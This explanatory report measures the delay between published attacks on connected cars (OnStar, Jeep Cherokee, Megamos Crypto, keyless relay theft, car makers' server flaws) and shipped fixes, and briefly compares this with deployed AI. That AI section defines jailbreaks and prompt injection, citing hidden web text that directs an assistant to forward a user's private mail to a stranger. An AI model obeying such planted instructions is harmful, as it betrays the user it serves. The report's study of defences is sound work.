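# From published attack to shipped defence: the delay in connected-vehicle security and what it suggests for the safety measures of deployed AI

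## What is the delay between a published attack and a shipped defence, and how is it measured?

Adoption lag, in vehicle security, is the time from the disclosure of a weakness to the arrival of a defence in cars that people drive. Since about 2010, researchers have published attacks on modern cars that braked single wheels against the driver's will, listened in on cabins over the mobile network, and opened locked cars by extending the radio link to a distant key. Many of the defences reached cars years later, and some still have not. The measured delay depends a good deal on which events are chosen as its start and end.

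### The vehicle and its makers

A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) exchanges data with outside systems, drives itself in part or in full, or does both. The term covers robotaxis, but also ordinary family cars with a built-in mobile connection and a lane-keeping assistant. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (Pham and Xiong, 2020), a review of 184 papers, covers vehicles at Level 2 (partial automation) and above.

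Small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) run almost everything in a connected car. One releases brake pressure based on wheel-speed readings; another controls fuel, air and spark. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that a luxury car has up to 70 ECUs, with tens of millions of lines of code in total.

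The units exchange messages over the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a shared two-wire line. Every message goes to every unit, and no message carries a field that identifies or authenticates its sender, as Pham and Xiong explain. A brake unit therefore cannot distinguish a genuine command from a forged one, and an attacker who controls any one unit can read all the traffic and send commands to the rest. Even the media player can give an attacker this access, because makers often connect it to the bus so that it can sound warning chimes or pass updates to other units. Checkoway and colleagues took over a car with a doctored song file.

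A telematics unit gives the car its own mobile-phone connection. General Motors' OnStar and BMW Assist are examples, and their services include crash reporting, early warning of mechanical faults and the tracking of stolen cars. The connection is also useful to an attacker because it works over any distance, carries data both ways and can be used to target one particular car. It links the car to the maker's cloud service, the servers that receive the car's reports and relay commands from the owner's phone. A weakness in those servers can expose many cars, but the maker can repair it without modifying the cars themselves.

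Automated driving adds cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite-navigation receivers, which software uses to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. Because these sensors rely on signals from outside the car, an attacker can sometimes send false ones without entering the car's network. GPS signals, for instance, contain nothing that directly authenticates their source.

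The car maker designs and sells the vehicle, but it buys many of the control units and sensors, and much of the software inside them, from suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. A repair may therefore have to start with one of these suppliers.

### From discovery to protection

A weakness in a telematics unit illustrates the stages. In the discovery stage, Checkoway and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Washington found that they could call a car's built-in modem and play it a crafted audio signal that loaded their own software, giving them remote control of the car.

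Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately first, so that work on a repair can start before thieves learn the method. They publish later, at a conference or in a journal. Both steps are called disclosure, and they can be months or years apart. A delay counted from the private warning is therefore longer than one counted from the paper, and comparing two cases means little unless both use the same starting point.

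A fix is available when the maker or its supplier has a redesigned part or corrected software that has passed its tests. It protects no one until it becomes a shipped defence, meaning a protection present in products that customers use. That happens when the first car with the fix reaches a buyer or the first car already on the road receives it. The fix must then spread to the maker's other models, to other makers' cars that share the weakness, and eventually to most cars in use. General Motors, whose OnStar unit the researchers had attacked, took about five years to complete its repair.

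How long this last stage takes depends largely on how the fix is delivered. A server-side fix, made on the company's own computers, protects every user at once. An over-the-air update, sent to the car by radio, can reach most connected cars quickly. A recall depends on owners making and keeping an appointment. A defence that needs new hardware, such as a different radio chip in the key, mostly reaches people only when they buy another car.

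### Three measures of the lag

Three end points are in common use, and they give very different numbers:

- The lag to the first product ends when one model on sale carries the defence. It shows how soon the industry could do the job, and little about the typical driver.
- The lag to all new products ends when every new car has the defence, often because a law demands it.
- The lag to half of the products in use ends when half of the cars on the road have it. This comes closest to the risk that the public bears.

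Good fleet statistics are rare for security defences but exist for safety equipment such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) dates its first appearance in the United States to model year 1995. A federal rule required it on light vehicles from September 2011, though the largest pickup trucks were exempt for some years. Older estimates from the same institute, reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, put stability control in a quarter of registered vehicles after 16 years and expected it to reach half after another four. Counted from the first product, because there was no disclosure to count from, the delay was about 16 years for all new cars and about 20 for half of the cars in use.

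Automatic emergency braking has spread at a similar speed. It arrived in model year 2006, and the Highway Loss Data Institute expects 51% of registered vehicles to have it in 2028, 22 years later. By the institute's figures, emergency braking was standard or optional on 36% of registered vehicles in 2023, but only an estimated 28% had it, because some buyers decline options. A security feature sold as an optional extra therefore counts towards the first-product lag, even though many owners of the same model don't have it.

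### A simple model of the fleet

Suppose that every new car sold from year *L* after disclosure carries the fix, that no older car ever receives it, and that owners replace the fleet evenly over *N* years. Each year's sales then renew 1/*N* of all cars. By year *t* the fixed cars have been on sale for *t* − *L* years, so the protected share of the fleet is

(*t* − *L*) / *N*

held at 0 before year *L* and at 1 once every older car has gone. The share reaches one half when *t* = *L* + *N*/2.

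Nobody publishes *N*, but under the model we can calculate it from the average age of cars. If cars are replaced at an even rate, the ages of those on the road are spread evenly from 0 to *N*, so their average age is *N*/2. *N* is therefore twice the average age, and the lag until the defence reaches half of the cars in use is *L* plus the average age.

The average vehicle age in the United States is high and still rising. Kirchner's *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* (2026) reports that a Toyota executive put it at a record 13 years in December 2026. Herald Economy's *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), a Korean newspaper article that draws on the Japanese daily Nikkei, gives the same figure, along with 10.4 years for 2008 and 12.6 for 2024. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) is the first-hand source for the 2025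 figure. Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* describes an industry factbook with another recent figure, 12.9 years. Using 12.9 instead of 13 would change the result by about a month.

Using 13 years gives *N* = 26. If *L* is 7, as an illustration, every new car has the fix seven years after disclosure. The protected share of the fleet is zero until year 7, then rises to 3/26 (about 12%) in year 10, 8/26 (31%) in year 15, one half in year 20 and the whole fleet in year 33. For an attack published in 2011, half the fleet would be protected in 2031 and all of it in 2044.

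Of the 20 years the fix takes to reach half the fleet, seven are due to the industry's delay in putting it into new cars and 13 to the slow turnover of cars. Even if every new car had included the fix from the day of disclosure, it would have taken 13 years to reach half the fleet. That turnover time depends on the average age of cars on the road. At the 2008 average age, with the same seven-year delay, the fix would have reached half the fleet in a little over 17 years.

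The result also varies by country. European cars are 12.5 years old on average, according to Observatoire Cetelem's *Europe’s car fleet*. It also shows the same gap between sales and stock for electric cars, which make up 17.4% of new cars but only 2.3% of the cars on the road. China's fleet is much younger, averaging under seven years, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026).

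| Fleet | Average age (years) | *N* (years) | Half protected, if *L* = 7 | All protected, if *L* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 26 | year 20 | year 33 |
| Europe | 12.5 | 25 | year 19.5 | year 32 |
| China | under 7 | under 14 | before year 14 | before year 21 |

### What the model leaves out

Owners scrap cars at different ages. S&P Global Mobility counted 289 million American light vehicles and a little over 16 million new registrations in 2024. At that rate, new cars would equal the whole fleet in number in about 18 years, rather than 26. The 26-year figure is higher because a minority of very old cars raises the average age. Strictly, the halfway mark falls at *L* plus the median age, which is probably somewhat lower than the average. With *N* = 18, the example gives 16 years instead of 20. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012), on Cars.com,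 estimated 24 years or more for the whole fleet, from about 10 million new passenger cars a year and 240 million registered vehicles. "About two decades" to the halfway mark is therefore a reasonable estimate for the United States, though perhaps a few years too high.

Stability control allows a rough check of the model. With *N* = 26 and a start at the rule of September 2011, the model gives a share of about 46% by late 2023. The Highway Loss Data Institute found the feature available on 80% of registered vehicles that year. Most of the difference probably comes from the years before the rule, when makers were already fitting the system by choice. In model year 2004 it was standard on 23% of vehicle series and optional on another 14%. The two estimates are much closer for a 95% share, which the model gives for 2036 and the institute, using separate scrapping rates for each age of car, forecasts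 for 2034. The model therefore suits a defence that enters all new cars at about the same time, but it underestimates how fast a defence spreads when makers phase it in early.

The largest omission is the retrofit, a repair to cars already sold, whether by recall, workshop visit or over-the-air update. CollisionWeek, an American trade publication, reported in August 2024 that a software upgrade was lowering thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars sold without electronic immobilisers, which keep an engine from starting without the right key. If a retrofit reaches a fraction *r* of the unprotected cars, the protected share rises from *p* to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). In the worked example, a retrofit that reached half of the older cars in year 7 would bring the halfway mark forward from year 20 to year 7. Whether a weakness can be fixed by retrofit therefore matters more than any plausible error in *N*.

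The formula also makes two smaller simplifications. It counts every car as vulnerable at the start, although many attacks work only on certain models, and it counts a fixed car as permanently safe, although attackers look for ways around fixes.

### The comparison with AI

The history of car security is relevant to artificial intelligence because in both fields attacks are published openly and private companies decide which defences to ship. Cars have the longer history, and Pham and Xiong found no strong connection between academic research and what the car industry implemented. It is reasonable to ask whether AI developers will repeat this pattern.

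A hosted model is an AI model that runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, who can change it there. Most people who use a chatbot use a hosted model. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download in the form of its parameters, the numbers set by training. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall or repair the copies people already have.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, such as a request for weapon instructions disguised as a scene in a novel. The attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim, because the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads as it works, and the system follows them against the user's wishes. For example, invisible text on a web page might direct an assistant to forward the user's private mail to a stranger.

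All three measures of lag also apply to deployed AI, with one adjustment. When a developer repairs a model hosted on its own servers, the first product and half of the products in use can receive the defence on the same day. Copies of an open-weight model are more like cars already sold, because the old version stays in use until its owner chooses to replace it.

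## How long have car makers taken to fix published attacks?

In the best-documented cases, car makers took between two hours and almost five years to fix a flaw after researchers reported it to them. Much of that range is explained by where the flaw was: makers have fixed their own servers within hours or weeks, while flaws in a chip or control unit inside the car have stayed open for years. The danger of the attack explains little of the range, because researchers could command other people's cars in both the fastest and the slowest cases.

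### OnStar: almost five years

The researchers who took over a car through its built-in modem warned General Motors in the spring of 2010, according to Cluley's *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (2015). They approached the industry before publishing. In UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award*, team member Tadayoshi Kohno explains that they saw the problem as industry-wide, not specific to one manufacturer. They therefore didn't name the car in their 2010 and 2011 papers, and they covered its make with masking tape in demonstrations. The public learned in September 2015 that it was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala.

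Critics of the first paper pointed out that its attacker had to connect equipment to the car's internal network, and that anyone with such access could cut the brake lines instead. Checkoway and colleagues responded in the second paper with attacks over Bluetooth and the mobile network. They were optimistic about repairs, writing that many of the specific flaws "have or will soon be addressed".

For OnStar this took more than three further years. GM put new software into later models. Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised* (2015) reports that in 2011 GM also worked with the mobile carrier Verizon to stop OnStar units from connecting to any server except GM's own. The researchers found that they could still reach vulnerable cars. The complete repair went out over the mobile network, in late 2014 according to Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*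 and in early 2015 according to Softpedia. A rollout that ran over the new year would fit both dates. Either way, the full repair came between four and a half and five years after the private warning.

That figure applies to cars already on the road. Buyers of later models got improved software sooner, so the delay before it first shipped in a product was shorter.

GM had no easy way to deliver the fix. The older OnStar units were not built to receive updates over the mobile network, and Cluley speculated that GM might have exploited a weakness in its own cars to install the patch. Jeff Massimilla, GM's head of product cybersecurity, also said that five years earlier the company "was not structured optimally to fully address the concern". The researchers largely agreed. In Techdirt's *It Only Took GM Five Years To Patch Dangerous Vulnerability*, Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team,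 says that car makers lacked capabilities that were standard for desktops and servers. In 2015, according to Techdirt, about 90% of GM's updates for new vehicles still required a USB stick or a visit to a dealer.

In July 2015 the hacker Samy Kamkar demonstrated a second OnStar flaw, using a device that intercepted traffic between GM's OnStar phone app and the OnStar service (Fortune, 2015). Cluley noted that GM appeared to have corrected its iPhone app within a couple of days. This was faster than the Impala fix partly because GM was better organised by then. GM could also send customers a new app through an app store, but it had no equivalent way to update a 2009 Impala.

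### The Jeep Cherokee: nine months, or three days

The Jeep Cherokee is the usual example of a fast response. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked into the car over the mobile network through its infotainment system. They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes while a journalist from Wired was driving. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes how the car ended up in a ditch. Wired published its article on 21 July 2015. Three days later, Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States (figure from Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

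The response was much slower when counted from private disclosure. According to Miller and Valasek's timeline, they first told Fiat Chrysler in October 2014 that a service in the infotainment system was open to attack. In spring 2015 they added that an attacker could get from there to the CAN bus and could get in over the mobile network. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, five days before the article and nine months after the first warning.

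Publicity changed how the patch reached drivers, though it did not produce the patch. Before the article, owners had to hear of an update and arrange to have it installed. Afterwards, Fiat Chrysler issued a formal recall and asked the carrier Sprint for a temporary fix on its network, according to Michigan Public (2015). Blocking an attack on the network works much like a server-side fix. GM had tried something similar with Verizon in 2011 and failed.

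All 1.4 million vehicles were eligible for the repair, but fewer received it. Owners had to install the software themselves from a USB stick or have a dealer do it. The recall date is therefore when the repair was available to everyone affected.

By 2015, Softpedia reports, Karl Koscher, one of the OnStar researchers, had concluded from the two cases that car makers act promptly only when researchers go public. His own team had avoided publicity because it thought the industry was not ready to issue a quick fix. The Jeep case supports him up to a point. However, Fiat Chrysler was already in trouble with the US Department of Transportation over 23 earlier recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles, which gave it another reason to move quickly. It also had a finished patch to distribute, whereas GM in 2010 had neither a patch nor a way to deliver one. Public pressure can make a company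 release a repair it already has, but it is harder to say whether it would have made GM's engineers much faster.

Tesla's response that summer also does not fit a simple rule. Two researchers emailed the company privately about flaws in the Model S, and Tesla invited them to a meeting. Michigan Public reported that by early August the company was sending patches over the air to all Model S customers, so it did not need a recall to reach them.

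### Megamos Crypto: a court order and no retrofit

Megamos Crypto is a cipher used by a small radio chip in the car key. The immobiliser checks the chip before it lets the engine start. Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo were among the makes that relied on this chip. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham found they could recover the chip's secret key and start a car without its original car key. They warned the chip's manufacturer in 2012 (accounts differ on whether in February or November) and planned to present their paper at a conference in August 2013.

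Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to stop the researchers from publishing the cipher. The researchers argued that the public had an interest in knowing about a weak lock on so many cars. The judge accepted that the details would help car thieves, and he also gave weight to the doubtful origin of the software from which the researchers had reconstructed the cipher. In June 2013 the court granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that barred publication of the paper with the cipher in it. After long negotiations, the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

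Delaying publication makes sense if the maker can use the time to protect its customers. Here, a repair required a new chip in every key and new electronics in every car. Volkswagen said in 2015 that its current Golf and Passat resisted the attack, but older models received no general retrofit. The two years of secrecy may have kept the method from some thieves, but they also left owners unaware that a mechanical steering lock might be worth buying.

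The Megamos Crypto case has a start date but no proper end date, because protection spreads only as people replace their cars. The same is true of relay theft of keyless cars. A table of completed repairs alone would omit Megamos Crypto and make the average delay look shorter.

### Patches that waited between supplier and car

A patch can also exist for months before any driver receives it. Several car makers' infotainment systems contain BlueSDK, a Bluetooth software package from the German company OpenSynergy. The security firm PCA Cyber Security found four flaws in it, named them PerfektBlue, and reported them to OpenSynergy in May 2024. OpenSynergy supplied patches to its customers about four months later, in September 2024. When PCA published its findings in July 2025, fourteen months after its report to OpenSynergy, some car makers had still not delivered the corrected software to drivers,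 and at least one had only recently learned of the problem.

The AirPlay flaws followed the same course. AirPlay is Apple's system for sending sound and pictures from a phone to another device, and CarPlay, which puts phone functions on a car's screen, uses related code. Apple provides this code to other manufacturers, who build it into their products. The security firm Oligo published a group of flaws it called AirBorne on 29 April 2025, after Apple had corrected its code. In September 2025, more than four months later, Oligo knew of no car maker that had adopted the correction. Apple could update its own phones directly, but not a car's infotainment unit.

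Checkoway and colleagues reported in 2011 that car makers bought software much as they bought mechanical parts, by writing a specification and contracting for a finished component. They often had no access to the source code. Units from different model years that did nearly the same job could contain completely different code, because different suppliers had made them. A library supplier's patch may therefore need separate work and testing for each unit that contains the library, and the car maker may be unable to do the work itself.

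The same arrangement also caused flaws. Almost all the weaknesses in the 2011 study arose where code from one organisation met code from another. The software modem in the OnStar unit, for example, was sound in the respects the researchers examined, but the code connecting it to the rest of the unit contained a mistake, apparently because its programmers had misunderstood the modem makers' assumptions.

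Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025) systematically measured the first part of this chain in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*. They examined flaws in the software of automotive systems-on-chip, which combine processors, radios and other functions on one chip. Their search of the US National Vulnerability Database, a public register of reported flaws, found 1,113 entries from 2018 to February 2025. They kept the 180 for which they could inspect both the faulty code and its correction.

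For each flaw they calculated a mitigation time in days. Normally it is

mitigation time = date the correction appeared in the public code − date of the public report

If the fix came before the report, they assumed the developers had found the flaw themselves. They counted from the day a programmer wrote the fix to the day it entered the public code, with a minimum of one day.

Most fixes took one to four months. One flaw that let software read past the end of a block of memory took 11 months to fix, and fixes to the Wi-Fi and inter-process communication modules took from one day to about a year.

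These times understate the delay that matters to a driver. The count starts at the public report, although the developers may have received a private warning months earlier. It stops when the corrected code becomes public, before the unit's supplier and the car maker have built it into an update and before any car has installed that update. OpenSynergy's four months fall at the upper end of the usual range, but the study did not measure the later stages, which took a further ten months or more in the PerfektBlue case.

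### Flaws on the makers' own servers

The fastest fixes in the record were to servers. Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found that two car brands ran their customer logins on the same identity platform, ForgeRock, and that an administrator's console on those servers still had its default password. With that access, they could take over a customer's account, unlock the car and start its engine. They tested the full attack in February 2026, using only their own cars and those of consenting owners. The brands' systems were fixed about two hours after the report, according to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026). Shah and Curry published in November 2026, about nine months after the test.

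Subaru was nearly as quick. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* explains that on 20 November 2024 the same two researchers found a weakness in its Starlink service that gave access to vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. An attacker who knew a customer's surname and postcode could have unlocked or started the car and retrieved a year of its location history. Subaru fixed the weakness within a day of the report, and the researchers published in January 2025.

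Kia took longer, about two months. In June 2024 Curry and three colleagues reported to Kia that flaws in its web systems let them take control of many cars using only a licence plate number. Kia told them in mid-August that it had fixed the problem, and they published in late September. The fix was quick compared with OnStar's, but even a company that controls its own servers can take weeks to investigate a report, change the software and test the result.

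The two-hour repair also looks less impressive because it came only after someone else had found the mistake, and the brands could have prevented the attack from the day they installed the system. ForgeRock told customers in its own security guide to remove or protect the console before putting a server into service, and the default password was in the documentation.

*Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) describes a similar case at Volkswagen. In December 2024 it emerged that data from around 800,000 electric Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda cars, including precise locations and owners' contact details, had been openly accessible on the internet for several months. Ethical hackers had followed up a whistleblower's tip, and the leak was closed before criminals used it. Adoption lag is measured from disclosure, so it leaves out the months before anyone noticed the leak.

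### The dated record

The table gives the elapsed time from the first private warning to the fix, except where it states another starting point.

| Case and what researchers showed | Private disclosure | Publication | Fix | Kind of fix | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM OnStar: remote control of most of the car's functions | Spring 2010 | 2010 and 2011, car unnamed; named September 2015 | Late 2014 to early 2015 | Update over the mobile network | 4½ to 5 years |
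| Megamos Crypto: starting a car without its key | 2012 | August 2015; planned for August 2013 | Some newer models only | New hardware | No general retrofit |
| Jeep Cherokee: remote control of transmission and brakes | October 2014 | 21 July 2015 | Patch 16 July 2015; recall 24 July | Dealer or USB update, plus network block | 9 months to the patch |
| GM OnStar phone app: interception of its traffic | July 2015 | 30 July 2015 | Within a few days | App update | About 2 days |
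| PerfektBlue: entry to infotainment over Bluetooth | May 2024 | July 2025 | Supplier September 2024; some car makers after July 2025 | Supplier's patch, then car update | 4 months for the supplier; over 14 months for some cars |
| AirPlay and CarPlay: entry to infotainment | Before April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | Apple by April 2025; no car maker known to Oligo by September 2025 | Supplier's patch, then car update | Over 4 months after Apple's fix |
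| Kia web systems: control of cars from a licence plate | June 2024 | September 2024 | By mid-August 2024 | Server-side | About 2 months |
| Subaru Starlink: control and location history | 20 November 2024 | January 2025 | 21 November 2024 | Server-side | Within a day |
| Login servers of two brands: unlocking and starting cars | February 2026 | November 2026 | Same day | Server-side | About 2 hours |

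The end dates mark different things. A server-side fix's end date is when every customer was protected, while the Jeep's is when a patch existed. Among the older cases, OnStar's end date comes closest to marking when the cars in use were protected. The Jeep's delay would be longer than nine months, by an unknown amount, if it were counted until half of the affected cars had the new software.

### What the vulnerability counts add

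Nine cases cannot show which kinds of flaw are common. Two studies from the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden use the National Vulnerability Database to examine this.

*Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) covers January 2018 to September 2024. Basu and Staron began with 172 search terms, such as the names of car makers, and refined the search to exclude false matches ("Audi" also finds "audio"). They then read the results and removed irrelevant entries, such as those describing an application as a "vehicle" for an attack. They sorted the remaining 1,663 vulnerabilities by hand into eight groups according to the part of the system at fault.

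The figures below are sums of their yearly counts for the periods before and after the start of 2022. The counts add up to 1,660, three fewer than the stated total.

| Location of the flaw | 2018–2021 | 2022–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and embedded software | 903 (80%) | 118 (22%) |
| External applications | 64 (6%) | 168 (32%) |
| Car makers' development and maintenance software | 58 (5%) | 97 (18%) |
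| Telematics | 51 (5%) | 64 (12%) |
| All other groups | 54 (5%) | 83 (16%) |

External applications are programs that communicate with the car from outside, such as phone apps, charging software and the systems of dealers and rental firms. Reports about them rose from 16 a year to about 61. Their share of all reports rose from 6% to 32%, but much of that increase came from a sharp fall in reports about chips. Those had been unusually numerous in 2019, when many flaws in Qualcomm chips entered the database. Excluding chips, the share of external applications rose from 28% to 41%.

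The second study appeared in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September 2026, and the University of Gothenburg publicised it on 21 October. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues analysed 413 vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024, cross-checked them against other security sources, and compared them with earlier research on 2010 to 2019. Öz reports that external applications were the largest group at 36.2%, followed by chips and embedded software at 23.5% and telematics at 14.8%. The university said the share of apps, websites and cloud services had grown nearly threefold, according to *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026). The share of external software still rose when the researchers applied the earlier study's method to the new records, so a change of categories is less likely to explain the result.

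The two studies cover the same 33 months and use the same main database, but the first lists 530 vulnerabilities and the second 413 because their selection of entries differs. The proportions are similar, with external applications making up 32% in one study and 36% in the other, and chips 22% and 24%. The shift towards software outside the car is therefore better established than either total.

Neither study measures how long fixes took, and the counts don't measure danger. Nordqvist reports that about 45% of the 413 vulnerabilities were rated high severity, but Basu told Öz that many reported flaws may not be exploitable remotely or give access to driving controls. Only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

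More of the flaws now lie in "external applications", the category that includes the servers Subaru repaired in a day and the two brands repaired in two hours. Repairs may well be getting faster for flaws on car makers' own servers, but the counts and the table do not show that repairs are getting faster overall. The category also covers software that belongs to charging companies, dealers and rental firms, which a car maker cannot repair itself, and a phone app needs its user to install the new version. Much of this software also contains code from elsewhere. In a separate part of the 2026 study, the researchers ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries, meaning ready-made components with known flaws. Not all of these will be exploitable in a car, and 20 projects may not represent the industry, but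 a fix for a flaw in a shared library has to travel the same route as the PerfektBlue patches.

### How representative is the record?

These cases became known because someone chose to publish them, which distorts the record. Slow cases attract more attention because a five-year delay makes a better news story than a routine repair. Car makers also find and fix many flaws without telling anyone, and the table omits these repairs, some of which were probably quick.

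The server cases have the opposite bias. Researchers who can unlock strangers' cars usually wait for the repair before they publish, as they did with Kia, Subaru and the two login servers. A flaw that a company never fixes may never become public, or may appear without a date. Shah's account of his second attack on the same two brands, through their Australian systems, gives no repair date, so the record includes only the American repair, which took two hours. Curry also took part in all three server cases, and companies may respond faster to a well-known researcher than to an unknown one.

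Repair times have not clearly improved over the years. The oldest completed repair was the slowest and the most recent was the fastest, but the oldest was made in a car and the most recent on a server. PerfektBlue and the AirPlay flaws are both recent and affect software in the car, and their repairs were slow. The later cases also coincide with the introduction of R155, the UN regulation that makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, so simply comparing early and late cases could not isolate the regulation's effect.

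The most serious difficulty is that a repair usually removes one instance of a flaw and leaves others of the same kind. When Checkoway and colleagues examined the Bluetooth software in their car, they found more than 20 uses of a command that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space provided. None was clearly safe, and the first one they investigated was enough to take over the unit. If the maker had quickly corrected only that line, the vulnerability would have counted as patched with a short adoption lag, even though about 20 suspect lines remained.

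Web flaws have recurred similarly. Researchers published serious weaknesses in the online systems of Ferrari, BMW, Porsche and other makers in January 2023, of Kia and later Subaru in 2024, and of the two brands in 2026. Each company repaired its own systems, but other companies went on making similar mistakes. Basu said she was surprised at how basic some of the weaknesses were, including passwords unchanged since installation. Her advice to keep driving controls strictly separate from infotainment addresses the same weakness that the Jeep attack exposed in 2015.

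Memory errors have lasted even longer. The OnStar attack of 2010 relied on a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites the program's own instructions or data. A missing check on the size or length of data was the most common cause of the 180 chip flaws that Basu and colleagues studied, accounting for 72 of them. GM fixed the OnStar flaw after almost five years, but programmers were still leaving out the same kind of check in automotive software more than a decade after the attack.

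## Why can many keyless cars still be stolen by a method published in 2011?

A relay attack extends the radio link between a keyless car and its distant key. It exploits the design of keyless entry, so a maker cannot stop it by fixing a software bug. The dependable defence is for the car to measure how far away the key is, which requires new radio parts in both car and key. The first models with such parts appeared in 2018, seven years after researchers at ETH Zurich published the attack, and car makers do not offer the parts for cars already sold. ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, has tried the attack on new models since 2016, and the record has no comparable measurements for any other vehicle attack.

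### Why encryption does not help

The driver of a keyless car can unlock it by touching the door handle and start it by pressing a button, while the key stays in a pocket. The car sends a low-frequency signal, at about 130 kHz, that carries only a metre or two. A key within range wakes, receives a challenge from the car, computes a response and sends it back on a higher frequency, which carries 10 to 100 metres. If the response is correct, the doors unlock. The car repeats the exchange through antennas in the cabin before it lets the engine start.

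Encryption ensures that only the right key can compute the response, but it doesn't show where that key is. The designers relied on the short range of the first signal to ensure that the key was nearby. In a relay attack, one thief holds an antenna near the door handle while another stands near the key, perhaps outside the owner's front door. Their equipment carries the car's signal to the key, which responds as usual. Because the thieves relay genuine messages without having to read, alter or forge them, a stronger cipher would make no difference.

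In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011), Francillon, Danev and Capkun showed that the method worked on ten models from eight manufacturers. One of the ten was an aftermarket system that they tested only in the laboratory. They built two relays, the first of which was a pair of loop antennas joined by a cable. The second shifted the car's signal up to 2.5 GHz, sent it through the air and shifted it back down beside the key. The key's response reached the car directly, so neither relay had to carry it.

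The equipment cost between $100 and $1,000. It worked with the key up to 50 metres from the car and out of sight. On some systems it could activate a key from 8 metres away, so a thief did not need to stand next to the owner. ADAC's technicians later built a version from everyday electronic parts that extended the link to up to a kilometre, according to The Star's *Major security flaws remain with remote keyless systems* (2018). Once started, the engine keeps running without the key until the fuel or battery runs out.

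Francillon and colleagues proposed simple precautions that owners could take at once, though these meant losing the keyless function. They also outlined a new system that would keep that function and use distance bounding, in which the car times the key's response to calculate the farthest away the key could be.

### How ultra-wideband measures distance

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Suppose that the car sends a challenge, the response arrives after a time *T*, and the key is known to need a time *K* to produce it. Then

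distance = 30 cm × (*T* − *K*) / 2

with both times in nanoseconds. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. For a key one metre away, the travel time is about 7 nanoseconds. For a key 30 metres away, it is 200.

The wireless relay of 2011 added only 15 to 20 nanoseconds in its own circuits. With the key 30 metres away, the car would measure a round trip of 215 to 220 nanoseconds, which corresponds to about 32 to 33 metres. A car that accepts only keys within two metres, a round trip of 13 nanoseconds, would stay locked. Better equipment could remove the relay's delay but not the other 200 nanoseconds, because no signal travels faster than light. Cryptography is still needed to make the response depend on an unpredictable challenge. Otherwise, a thief's device could send the response early and make the key seem closer.

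Older keyless systems could not make this measurement with the signal they used. One cycle of a 130 kHz wave lasts about 7,700 nanoseconds, and light travels 2.3 km in that time. Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio spreads its signal over a very broad range of frequencies, which allows pulses only a few nanoseconds long and makes their arrival times much easier to measure precisely.

Many makers first chose a simpler fix, a motion sensor that turns off the key's radio after the key has been still for a while. Which? (2020), the British consumer organisation, found that most manufacturers had introduced such keys, including Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Skoda. The sensor protects a key left on a hall table overnight, but not one in the pocket of someone walking round a supermarket, which was the example in the 2011 paper. ADAC also objects that thieves have some time to act after the owner puts the key down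 and before it switches off.

Other measures make a keyless car less convenient to use. Tesla offered a PIN that the driver enters before setting off, and Subaru and Mercedes let owners switch off the key after locking the car. Kia sold existing owners a protective case for £9.99.

### Ten years of tests

ADAC tries to open and start every keyless car that goes through its general test programme. In its first published results, in March 2016, all 24 cars were vulnerable. According to Auto Express's *Tests uncover major security risk to keyless cars*, ADAC said it made no sense that a more expensive locking system was much easier to break into than an ordinary one. *Diebstahl bei Keyless Fahrzeugen*, from the Swiss motoring club TCS, describes a joint test with ADAC in which every keyless car could be opened and driven away within seconds.

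The 2018 Land Rover Discovery was the first car to pass the relay-attack test. By the time Auto Express published *Almost all keyless car systems vulnerable to relay attacks*, the testers had opened and started 230 of 237 cars and either opened or started four more. According to Which? (2019), the other three were the Discovery, the Range Rover and the Jaguar I-Pace, all of which used ultra-wideband (UWB) radio.

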